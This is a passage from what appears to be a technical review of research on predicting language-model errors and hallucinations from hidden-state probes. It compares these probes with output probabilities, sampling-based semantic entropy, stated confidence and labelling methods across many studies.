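The same method worked much less well on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the ordinary chat model, than on a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for long reasoning. Together with the Qwen2.5 result, this suggests that such training can weaken the signal before the reasoning starts and strengthen it afterwards. The probes remained specific to the kind of task. One trained on MATH reached 0.83 on GSM8K but only 0.63 on logic puzzles.

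Both studies compare different problems with one another, so their probes may partly be detecting how hard a problem is. The same doubt applies to *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), which reports AUROCs of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 from the first fifth of the reasoning in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It used 86 questions with three attempts each, and for most questions all three attempts had the same outcome.

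### Which attempt will fail?

Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem is one way to rule out difficulty as the explanation for a signal. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters with two software-repair tasks that an agent, a model working in many steps with tools, attempted ten times each. The agent succeeded nine times on one task and once on the other. If each attempt is scored by its task's failure rate, the AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 attempts but exactly 0.5 within either task, because all ten attempts have the same score. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that a study with only one attempt per problem cannot distinguish a signal that predicts whether a particular attempt will fail from one that only tracks difficulty, however high the AUROC.

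*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports that correctness predictors lose much of their AUROC, across models and benchmarks, when they have to rank attempts at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) gives the most detailed single case. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token, so a probe can read the same layer on each pass. In a side test, probes ranked finished answers of varying quality. A probe at layer 8 picked one of the best answers 40% of the time after the first pass, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% for random choice.

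The main test used logic questions that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In earlier versions of the paper, the probe read the hidden states up to the line with the final answer. Kirin found that the correct conclusion appeared before that line in 56% of the answers, so the probe might only have been checking a conclusion already written. In the new version, the probe reads the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, and the test excludes answers that contain a conclusion by that point.

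On 412 such answers, 45 of them wrong, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. DeBERTa, a text classifier that Kirin fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens, did about as well as the probe, at 0.770. But when Kirin labelled each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last, the classifier fell to 0.523, while the probe rose slightly to 0.777.

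Kirin repeated the test on 1,164 harder questions and added facts about each question to the comparison, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it needs. These facts and the token probabilities together scored 0.681, and the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Combining everything gave 0.734, but the gain over 0.681 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The probe picked up some differences between right and wrong attempts at the same question. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it scored the right one higher 74% of the time, against 52% for the question facts and token probabilities. But a simple word-frequency classifier reached 75%. In most pairs the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one, and the probe did well on those pairs but no better than chance on the rest. It may therefore mostly detect attempts that are moving quickly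 towards a conclusion. The same comparison within questions gave 53% on GSM8K and 57% on a sister model, neither clearly above chance.

Even a probe that reads the whole reasoning text misses some kinds of failure. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, had Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters solve hard mathematics problems. They stopped each failed attempt at many points and sampled 4 to 16 new continuations from each point. They used the share of continuations that ended correctly to sort the failures into problems that were out of reach from the start, attempts that could still have succeeded from any point tested, and attempts in which one step ended the chance of recovery.

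The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used 11 text features. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being right to 81% of the attempts that a single step had ruined. It made the same mistake at a similar rate on problems beyond the model's ability, but on only 47% of the failed attempts that could still have succeeded. A probe with different training labels and settings made this mistake more often on the recoverable attempts than on the ruined ones, so the pattern depends on the probe's design.

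The evidence on agents is the most discouraging. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed runs in which two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B, each attempted the same 500 software-repair tasks ten times. They trained probes on the hidden states after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. Early in a run, these probes and the other monitors they tested had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing runs of the same task. Prediction improved later in the run and was easier for weaker agents.

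### Forecasts that barely depend on the reasoning

Long reasoning does not always decide the answer. Sarfati and colleagues studied two open models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that were specially trained to forecast real events. A typical prompt contains a question and about five news articles. They made the larger model answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning section after the prompt, then compared these answers with the ones it gave after normal reasoning.

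The model's immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the 302 test questions. The figures were 64% and 56% on two sets of later news questions. Its stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and returned the same wrong answer in 72%.

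This result concerns the model's output, but probes on the smaller model are consistent with it. They already reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, and a probe that read most of the reasoning did no better. Forecasting from articles is more like looking up a fact than doing a calculation. The smaller model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when its prompt contained the right answer and on 26% to 33% when it did not, and more reasoning cannot supply a missing article. In mathematics, the model may not have an answer until it has calculated one, so probing later in the reasoning can improve prediction more.

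### Saving computation

If a probe can recognise the problems a cheap model will solve, an operator can keep the expensive one for the rest. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options: two Qwen-based models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels. For every problem, their router picks the option i with the highest value of

p̂ᵢ − λ·cᵢ

where p̂ᵢ is the probe's estimate that option i will succeed, cᵢ is its average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH the router matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less money.

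That comparison is with the most expensive option. Using medium effort for every problem gave 91.4% accuracy for $11.78, while one setting of the router gave 91.7% for $10.35, about 12% less. On the 30 AIME problems, the router matched the best option for 37% less. On GSM8K, one of the cheap models was already as good as any other option, so the router did not improve on it.

Stopping early can also save work. Zhang and colleagues let a model stop reasoning once their probe gave an intermediate answer a high probability of being correct, which cut the text the model wrote by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. Sarfati and colleagues saved 30% to 47% by having the model answer at once whenever the immediate pass put most of its probability on a few answers, and accuracy stayed within about one point of full reasoning.

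Deciding whether to abandon an agent's run is harder, because stopping the wrong run discards work that would have succeeded. In simulations with the recorded runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs early solved more tasks on a fixed budget only if the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Using another model's success rates to choose which tasks to attempt worked better than stopping runs early.

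## Where in an answer does the error show?

An error shows most clearly at the words that state the answer. In open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, a probe at the last token of the answer itself predicts whether it is right with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 to 0.96 on arithmetic word problems. A probe at the end of the question reaches only 0.73 to 0.77 on trivia and 0.72 to 0.83 on word problems. In long replies, probes on models of up to 70 billion parameters can mark individual names and dates as probably false. They still miss many false details, and probes of this kind have the most trouble with errors that a model repeats almost every time it answers the question.

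Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, despite a high pre-answer score. Suppose it makes the same mistake in a longer reply: "A. A. Milne was born in London in 1892, studied at Cambridge and published *Winnie-the-Pooh* in 1926." The question is about a famous author, and everything in the reply is true except the birth year. A pre-answer probe gives the whole reply a single score, which would be high here. To find the mistake, a detector has to read the hidden states at the birth year.

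### The first generated token

In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023) tested six open models from the OpenLLaMA, OPT and Falcon families, with 6.7 to 40 billion parameters, on questions about general trivia, capitals, founders and places of birth. They took their readings at the last prompt token, which they call the first generation position.

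At the first token of the reply, a small neural network using the last layer's MLP activations predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80, and one using attention scores reached 0.61 to 0.81. The probabilities for the first token gave 0.59 to 0.72. About 96% of the replies began with a line break, so the first token gave almost no information about errors, but the activations that produced it did.

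The researchers also tried averaging over all the generated tokens and reading only the final one, but neither gave a meaningful improvement. Later work suggests that this is because neither method singles out the words that state the answer, rather than because the reply adds nothing to what the prompt already reveals.

Snyder and colleagues counted a reply as right if it contained the reference answer, so a reply that gave the correct birthplace and then invented a career would pass. They left replies with several facts to later work.

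### The tokens that state the answer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* tested base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets and let the models reply at any length. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut might name Hartford and then describe the city. The study defines the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would affect whether the reply is correct, in this case "Hartford".

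The researchers located these tokens in three ways. For tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, they used simple rules. For open questions, they searched the reply for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they had Mistral 7B Instruct copy out the short answer and checked that the copied words occurred in the reply. They allowed up to five tries and dropped the question if all failed. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, the four models successfully extracted the answers from their own replies 95% to 99% of the time. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o located exact answer tokens with 96.6% accuracy.

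On open questions, this procedure locates right answers by matching the reference and wrong ones by prompting a model. The marked start and end points may therefore differ slightly between the two, and a probe could detect that difference rather than the error itself.

The probe was a logistic regression on one layer's MLP output, with the best layer chosen separately for each position. The table gives the AUROC range across the four models.

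| Task | End of question | Last token of the reply | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.73–0.77 | 0.71–0.83 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Who played a given film role | 0.74–0.78 | 0.72–0.82 | 0.78–0.85 |
| Questions with supplied documents (HotpotQA) | 0.53–0.63 | 0.57–0.68 | 0.74–0.77 |
| Which person a pronoun refers to (Winobias) | 0.77–0.82 | 0.59–0.86 | 0.89–0.93 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.72–0.83 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.92–0.96 |

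In almost every dataset and model, the signal is strong right after the prompt, weakens as the model writes, and peaks at the exact answer tokens. It is about as strong at the token just after the answer as at the last exact answer token. It rises again near the end of the reply, but not as high. By then the text may be about something else, and the last hidden state is mainly used to choose the next token or to stop.

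Choosing the right token does not always help much. For the base version of Mistral 7B on trivia, the signal scored 0.84 at the exact answer token and 0.83 at the last token of the reply. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same model's signal was stronger at the end of the question (0.88) than at the answer (0.84).

Output probabilities are also more informative at some tokens than at others. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured how concentrated the probabilities were at the first answer token that carries content. In three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this measure predicted errors on factual questions as well as, or slightly better than, comparing ten sampled answers. They note that the method is limited for confident falsehoods and long replies.

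### Errors that a model repeats

The same hidden states also reveal something about the kind of error. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern in those answers. It then trained a probe for each pattern, using hidden states from the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

| Pattern in the 30 answers | AUROC across four models |
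|---|---|
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| No answer in at least half | 0.85–0.88 |
| Right in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 0.61–0.68 |
| The same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |

When asked repeatedly who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, Mistral 7B Instruct gave more than ten different names and gave the correct one, Frederick Forsyth, once. The probes detect this kind of inconsistency well. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the same model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once. Consistent errors like this are much harder to detect, probably because the model's hidden state is similar whether the answer it consistently gives is wrong or right.

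Repeated errors are easier to recognise in arithmetic, where the probe for this pattern reached 0.85 to 0.91 in three of the models and 0.69 in the fourth. A wrong calculation may leave traces that a wrong association between a name and a fact does not.

### Detectors trained on one skill

The researchers also trained a probe on each of the ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most of the reported AUROCs were above 0.5, but they are weaker evidence for a general signal of correctness than they seem, because the researchers took the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC for each test. A probe that ranked answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, counted as 0.7.

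They then compared the transferred probes with a simple measure that needs no training, the lowest score the model gave to any of the exact answer tokens it wrote. The probes rarely did better, and mostly when the tasks called on similar skills, for example from trivia to film roles, or among tasks that need common sense. One exception was transfer from trivia to arithmetic, which worked less well in reverse. The researchers could not explain it. They conclude that models encode several skill-specific notions of correctness. In practice, this means a detector needs training examples of the kind of answer it will check, as Ji and colleagues also found for readings at the prompt.

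### Names, dates and citations in long replies

A reply about Milne's life contains many exact answers, and nobody has marked them in advance. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the main tests on three other open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

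Training required labels for individual words. The researchers collected long replies to thousands of prompts about biographies, science, court cases and research literature, and asked the models for as many specific details as possible. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out names, dates, quantities and citations, searched the web for each, and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted details with either of the last two labels as hallucinations. They discarded any passage Claude picked out that did not match the reply word for word, because Claude sometimes invented passages.

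The labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a test with 904 errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia text, the labeling procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. It also counts unverifiable details as hallucinations, so a probe that simply reacts to obscure names could appear to detect some hallucinations.

The probe is a logistic regression that gives each token i a score p(i) from its hidden state, at a layer about 95% of the way up the model. A labelled passage takes the highest score among its tokens:

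score(passage) = max p(i) over the tokens i in the passage

Taking the maximum score matters because a passage is often longer than the mistake in it. Obeso and colleagues give the example "born in 2002", where only "02" may be wrong. In the reply about Milne, a tokenizer might split "1892" into "18" and "92". If the probe scored them 0.08 and 0.81, the whole date would get 0.81. During training, the researchers first penalised the probe's errors on single tokens, then gradually shifted the weight to its errors on whole passages, so that it could learn which token in a passage carries the signal.

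*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) supports this approach. It found that in RAGTruth, the collection of human-labelled answers, the first token of a hallucinated passage was far easier to detect than later ones. Once a model has written a wrong first name, a matching surname may be a natural continuation.

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with semantic entropy, a sampling method. To score a detail in a long reply, this method samples ten continuations of the text before the detail, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The table lists AUROCs for the 8-billion-parameter model first, then the 70-billion-parameter one. The version of the probes with adapters also trains small additions to the model's layers, which can change what the model writes.

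| Test | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual replies | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| Long medical replies, not in training | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
| Trivia | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.81 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH), not in training | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.79 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long replies, where continuations can differ in meaning without any of them being false. The trivia scores are high partly because the test kept only questions that the model answered correctly all five times or incorrectly all five times. That filter removes the uncertain cases, so the scores are not comparable with the 0.82 to 0.85 at exact answer tokens.

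Even on long replies, the 70-billion-parameter model's linear probe caught only 65% of the hallucinated details at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones, and the version with adapters caught 72%. The researchers judge this too unreliable for practical use. Their method can also miss errors in which every name is real but the relation between them is false, although the labelling sometimes marked a whole clause in such cases.

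Probes trained only on trivia had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long replies than probes trained on long replies, while probes trained on long replies came within 0.05 of trivia-trained probes on trivia. Probes transferred much better between models. When one model read another model's replies, a probe on the reading model usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on that model's own text, so much of what these probes detect must be visible to any capable model that reads the reply.

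The mathematics result is surprising because the probes' training labels covered only factual details. Each solution's score was the highest score of any of its tokens, and the probes separated right from wrong solutions about as well as they separated true from false details in long replies. On the smaller model, semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe (0.852 against 0.845). Length may explain part of the probes' success, since longer solutions have more chances to contain a high score and hard problems tend to need longer solutions.

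### Reading the whole answer at once

Gnosis, the method in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025), uses the whole reply instead of one chosen token. It compresses the last-layer hidden states of every token in the prompt and reply to 192 positions, whatever the length of the text. It also shrinks each head's table of attention weights to a 256 by 256 grid. Small networks summarise both, and a final layer turns the summaries into an estimated probability that the answer is right. These additions have about 5 million parameters, and the language model itself stays unchanged.

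The researchers trained Gnosis separately for five open models of 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, on about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. The table gives AUROCs for the smallest and largest models. The single-token probe reads only the final token of the answer. The judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reads the question and answer as text.

| Test | Qwen3 1.7B: Gnosis | Qwen3 1.7B: single-token probe | gpt-oss-20b: Gnosis | gpt-oss-20b: Gemini judge |
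|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Trivia | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that correctness is a property of the full text, not of its final token. But a probe at the exact answer tokens can also do much better than one at the end of a reply, so Gnosis may gain mainly because its input includes those tokens. Gnosis's advantage over text-based checking also does not hold for every model, since the judge did better on two of the three tests for gpt-oss-20b.

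Combining hidden states with attention helped on mathematics but not on trivia. On trivia with Qwen3 1.7B, hidden states alone reached 0.87 and attention alone 0.78. On mathematics, each reached 0.92 alone, and together they reached 0.95.

Gnosis needed only the first 40% of a mathematics solution to match what the single-token probe and an 8-billion-parameter grading model achieved on complete solutions. The researchers describe its performance at that point as near its peak on both mathematics and trivia, although they trained it only on complete replies. A system in live use would not know when it had reached 40%, because it cannot tell how long the reply will be. The first 40% also includes the prompt, so some of this early success may come from recognising hard problems. A model that reasons at length may also have written a candidate answer by then.

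### What only the written words reveal

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, hidden states predict errors better at the exact answer tokens than at the end of the question. The gap is 0.06 to 0.10 on trivia but 0.13 to 0.23 on arithmetic, where the model still has to calculate. It is also wide for questions with supplied documents, where predictions from the end of the question were close to chance in some models.

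*DRIFT* (2026) measured how error detection changes as a detector is given more of an answer. The detector was trained on questions with complete answers, then tested on increasing portions of Qwen2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. AUROC rose steadily, by a total of 4.9 points from the first 5% of the answer to the full answer. On that test, the question and the opening words already contained most of the information the detector could use.

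Reading the hidden state at the answer matters most when a model gives different answers to the same question, because the state at the last prompt token is the same for all of them. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* used the probe at the exact answer tokens to choose one of the 30 sampled answers to each question. For Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia, this gave 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for the most probable answer and 67% for the most common of the 30. Llama 3 8B Instruct gained less, and the base version of Mistral 7B gained nothing.

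The gains were largest where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. In this group, the probe raised Mistral 7B Instruct's accuracy from 11% to 53%, and on the question about the Welsh town it picked the single "Blaenavon" over 29 copies of "Caerleon". Nobody could select these questions without already knowing the right answers. But the result shows that a probe can sometimes rank a right answer above a wrong one that the model gives much more often, even though it does poorly at detecting a repeated error from the wrong answer alone.

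That limit applies to Milne's birth year. A token-level probe can flag only the "92" in the reply, which a probe that reads the hidden state at the prompt cannot do. But if the model would write 1892 in nearly every sample, the error is of the kind that probes detect least well, and its score may be no higher than the score for 1926, which is correct.

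## How do internal signals compare with output probability, repeated sampling and stated confidence?

Comparing several sampled answers often predicts errors better than output probability or stated confidence does, and a probe on hidden states can do nearly as well with a fraction of the computation. But the ranking of the methods depends on when the probe reads the hidden state, how closely its training questions resemble the test questions, and how researchers decide which answers are right. In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, adding hidden states to a full set of output-based signals raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06.

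### What each method has to work with

Output probability is the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Computing it takes one run and access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. Sampling consistency needs only text, but the model has to answer the question five to ten more times. Stated confidence also needs only text, since the model adds a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure" to its answer. A probe needs the hidden states, and a correctness probe also needs training questions with known answers. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computing time.

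Kadavath and colleagues also proposed a mixed method, P(True). The model is given the question and its own proposed answer, then asked whether the answer is right. The score is the probability it gives to "True".

A probe at the last prompt token uses only information from the question. Output probability also depends on the answer the model gives, such as "1892", and sampling consistency uses ten complete answers. If output probability reached an AUROC of 0.80 and a pre-answer probe reached 0.75, the extra information in the answer could explain the whole gap. The probe has an advantage on the kinds of question it was trained on, because it learns from labelled examples.

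Like a pre-answer probe, sampling consistency normally gives one score per question, whereas output probability and stated confidence can differ between two attempts.

### Semantic entropy

Measuring agreement is harder than it sounds, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning first. The model answers the question ten times with random sampling. A second language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

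H = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For ten answers, the entropy ranges from 0, when they all mean the same thing, to 2.30, when they all mean different things. The main version of the method also weights answers by their token probabilities, but counting answers worked about as well and needs only the text of the answers.

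Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across five sets of questions and six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. P(True) reached 0.70, and an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer reached 0.69. A logistic regression on the model's final hidden state also reached 0.69, and it did worse when its training questions came from another set. That score probably understates what a probe can do, because the regression had only 400 training questions per set, far fewer than many probe studies use.

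The grouping step can go wrong. LLaMA 2 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

A more serious problem is that the method misses repeated errors, because ten identical wrong answers also give an entropy of 0. Mistral 7B Instruct's 29 answers of "Caerleon" and one of "Blaenavon" would give only 0.15 nats. Farquhar and colleagues aim the method at answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed, and say that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

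*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors that vary between samples become much rarer as models grow, while errors that repeat across samples stay equally common or become more common. If that trend holds for larger models, sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. Switching to a probe does not solve this, because all four types of detector in the study performed poorly on repeated errors. The study also added hidden states from a second model, since different models often repeat different errors, and this improved detection considerably.

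### Predicting the entropy from one hidden state

Sampling ten extra answers per question to predict an error takes a lot of compute. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state. They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the entropy, and divided the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, choosing the cut-off that made each group as uniform as possible. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it can use any collection of questions.

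On short answers, probes at the end of the answer distinguished high from low entropy with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95. Probes at the last prompt token did only slightly worse, so the hidden state already holds information about how much the answers will vary before the model starts writing. Some of the highest scores arise because one biomedical dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers, and a probe can do well by recognising that type of question.

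Giving Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although the probe was trained without such passages.

To see whether these entropy probes also predict errors, the researchers compared them with probes trained on correctness, using five models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. On familiar datasets the two kinds performed about equally, with average AUROC differences ranging from 0.02 in favour of correctness probes to 0.03 in favour of entropy probes. On new datasets the entropy probes scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher, but they still predicted errors less well than sampling ten answers. The short-answer comparisons used hidden states from the end of the answer, so they do not show that entropy probes have the same advantage before the model answers.

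Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons why entropy probes transfer better than correctness probes. Entropy is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness depends on outside facts and sometimes on faulty labels. A correctness probe may also learn which topics in its training set the model tends to get wrong, which is little help on a new set.

### Three signals on the same questions

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, a pre-answer probe and sampling consistency in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The probe had learned to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree, as in the work on semantic entropy. The researchers then measured how well each signal predicted correctness on 842 test items for which all three were available. They used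 the Brier score, which splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, which is 28% here, giving an uncertainty of 0.20. A constant score of 0.28 would therefore have a Brier score of 0.20.

| Signal | ECE (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
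|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Pre-answer probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best calibration but the worst Brier score, because its recalibrated values clustered around the average success rate. The probe achieved most of the resolution of sampling without generating an answer. Some of the resolution in all three rows probably comes from differences between tests, since the researchers recalibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and test.

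A simple classifier that used only the words of the question also predicted disagreement well. At the first layer where the probes became informative, they did not outperform this classifier in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual test. At their best layer, the probes outperformed it in all 11, by 0.04 to 0.13, but choosing the best layer on the same data somewhat inflates their results.

Stated confidence was also unstable. The researchers asked for it as a number, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing, and the rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether stated confidence or output probability is better, and finds that the result can depend on how researchers measure the comparison, even when the answers are identical.

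In reasoning models, the text generated before the answer affects each of these signals. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-14B and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. They trained a probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict errors from the hidden state between the reasoning and the final answer. On trivia, Qwen's answer probability had an AUROC of only 0.64, against 0.83 for its stated confidence. This is probably because the reasoning has usually settled on an answer already, so the model gives that answer a high probability whether or not it is right. The probe did better than stated confidence on two question sets it had not trained on, with 0.91 against 0.81 on simple questions about named things and 0.83 against 0.71 on questions from Google searches.

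Those AUROCs mostly reflect the difference between questions the model can answer and questions it can't. When the probe was used to compare several answers to the same question, its AUROC fell to about 0.65, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. The probe also failed on repeated errors, giving an average score of 0.67 when Qwen chose the same wrong option in a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options.

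*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found little difference on code between a probe and output-based confidence when both scored the same attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe had an AUROC of 0.68 and output probability had 0.70. For DiffuCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model that refines many tokens at once, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for a measure of how spread out the token probabilities were, but this comparison used only 19 problems.

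### What hidden states add

A probe can match output probability because both contain the same information, or because each contains something different. To separate these cases, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined every output-based signal they had and measured the improvement from adding hidden states:

gain = AUROC(output signals + hidden states) − AUROC(output signals)

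The tests used two cybersecurity tasks with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, the model read the description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its official identifier. A response counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that does not exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counted as right. The second task consisted of multiple-choice questions. Each model gave about 8,700 responses to the first task and 1,750 to the second.

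The output signals came in five blocks: the answer itself, surface features such as length, the text of the response or chosen option, the prompt, and generation signals, which included token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. A logistic regression on each block gave a score, and another logistic regression combined the scores. The second version of the detector also used a score from a probe at the answer tokens.

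The researchers fixed their rules before looking at the labels. They used the same training and test splits for both versions and kept all responses to a prompt on the same side of each split. They checked that the combined baseline was at most slightly worse than its best single block, because a poorly combined baseline would make the hidden states look more useful than they are.

| Model and task | Output signals | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
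|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains were statistically significant. The first task left little room for improvement, because a classifier that used only the identifiers in Qwen's response already reached 0.983. That classifier may have memorised many of the invented identifiers, since the same ones could appear in both training and test responses.

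Multiple choice is the more informative test. Llama usually wrote an explanation with its choice, and adding that text to the baseline reduced hidden states' gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the generation signals (token probabilities and repeated answers) lowered Qwen's baseline from 0.820 to 0.568, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.825. Hidden states therefore replaced nearly everything the generation signals had contributed, so most of the information in the two sources seems to overlap. The small gains also understate the practical value of a probe, because the baseline includes repeated sampling, which takes more compute than reading one hidden state.

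Li and colleagues read the hidden states at the answer, so their result does not show what a pre-answer signal adds. The closest evidence is from Kirin, who found no statistically clear gain early in the reasoning once the baseline included facts about the question.

### Faulty labels, answer length and leaked answers

All these comparisons rely on labels that mark answers as right or wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much the labels matter, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three question sets. It compared GPT-4o mini's judgments with a rule used in many earlier studies, which counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3. With Mistral on Google questions, the AUROC of output probability was 0.85 under the overlap labels and 0.58 under GPT-4o mini's. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73.

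Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers. The language-model judge's agreement score with their consensus was 0.72, and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so it overstates how often ROUGE-L mislabels answers.

Answer length partly explains the inflated scores. ROUGE-L penalised long answers and consistently scored those over 100 tokens below the cut-off, even when they were right, so a detector could score well by reacting to length. Answers that the judge labelled wrong also tended to be longer. The length of a single answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, reached 0.77 and 0.73, an improvement of only 0.04 over answer length for Mistral.

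Using a language-model judge instead of word overlap still leaves some labelling errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared seven such judges and found that the number and direction of labelling errors depend on the label source. If a reference answer is short, a strict judge may reject a longer answer because it adds correct facts missing from the reference.

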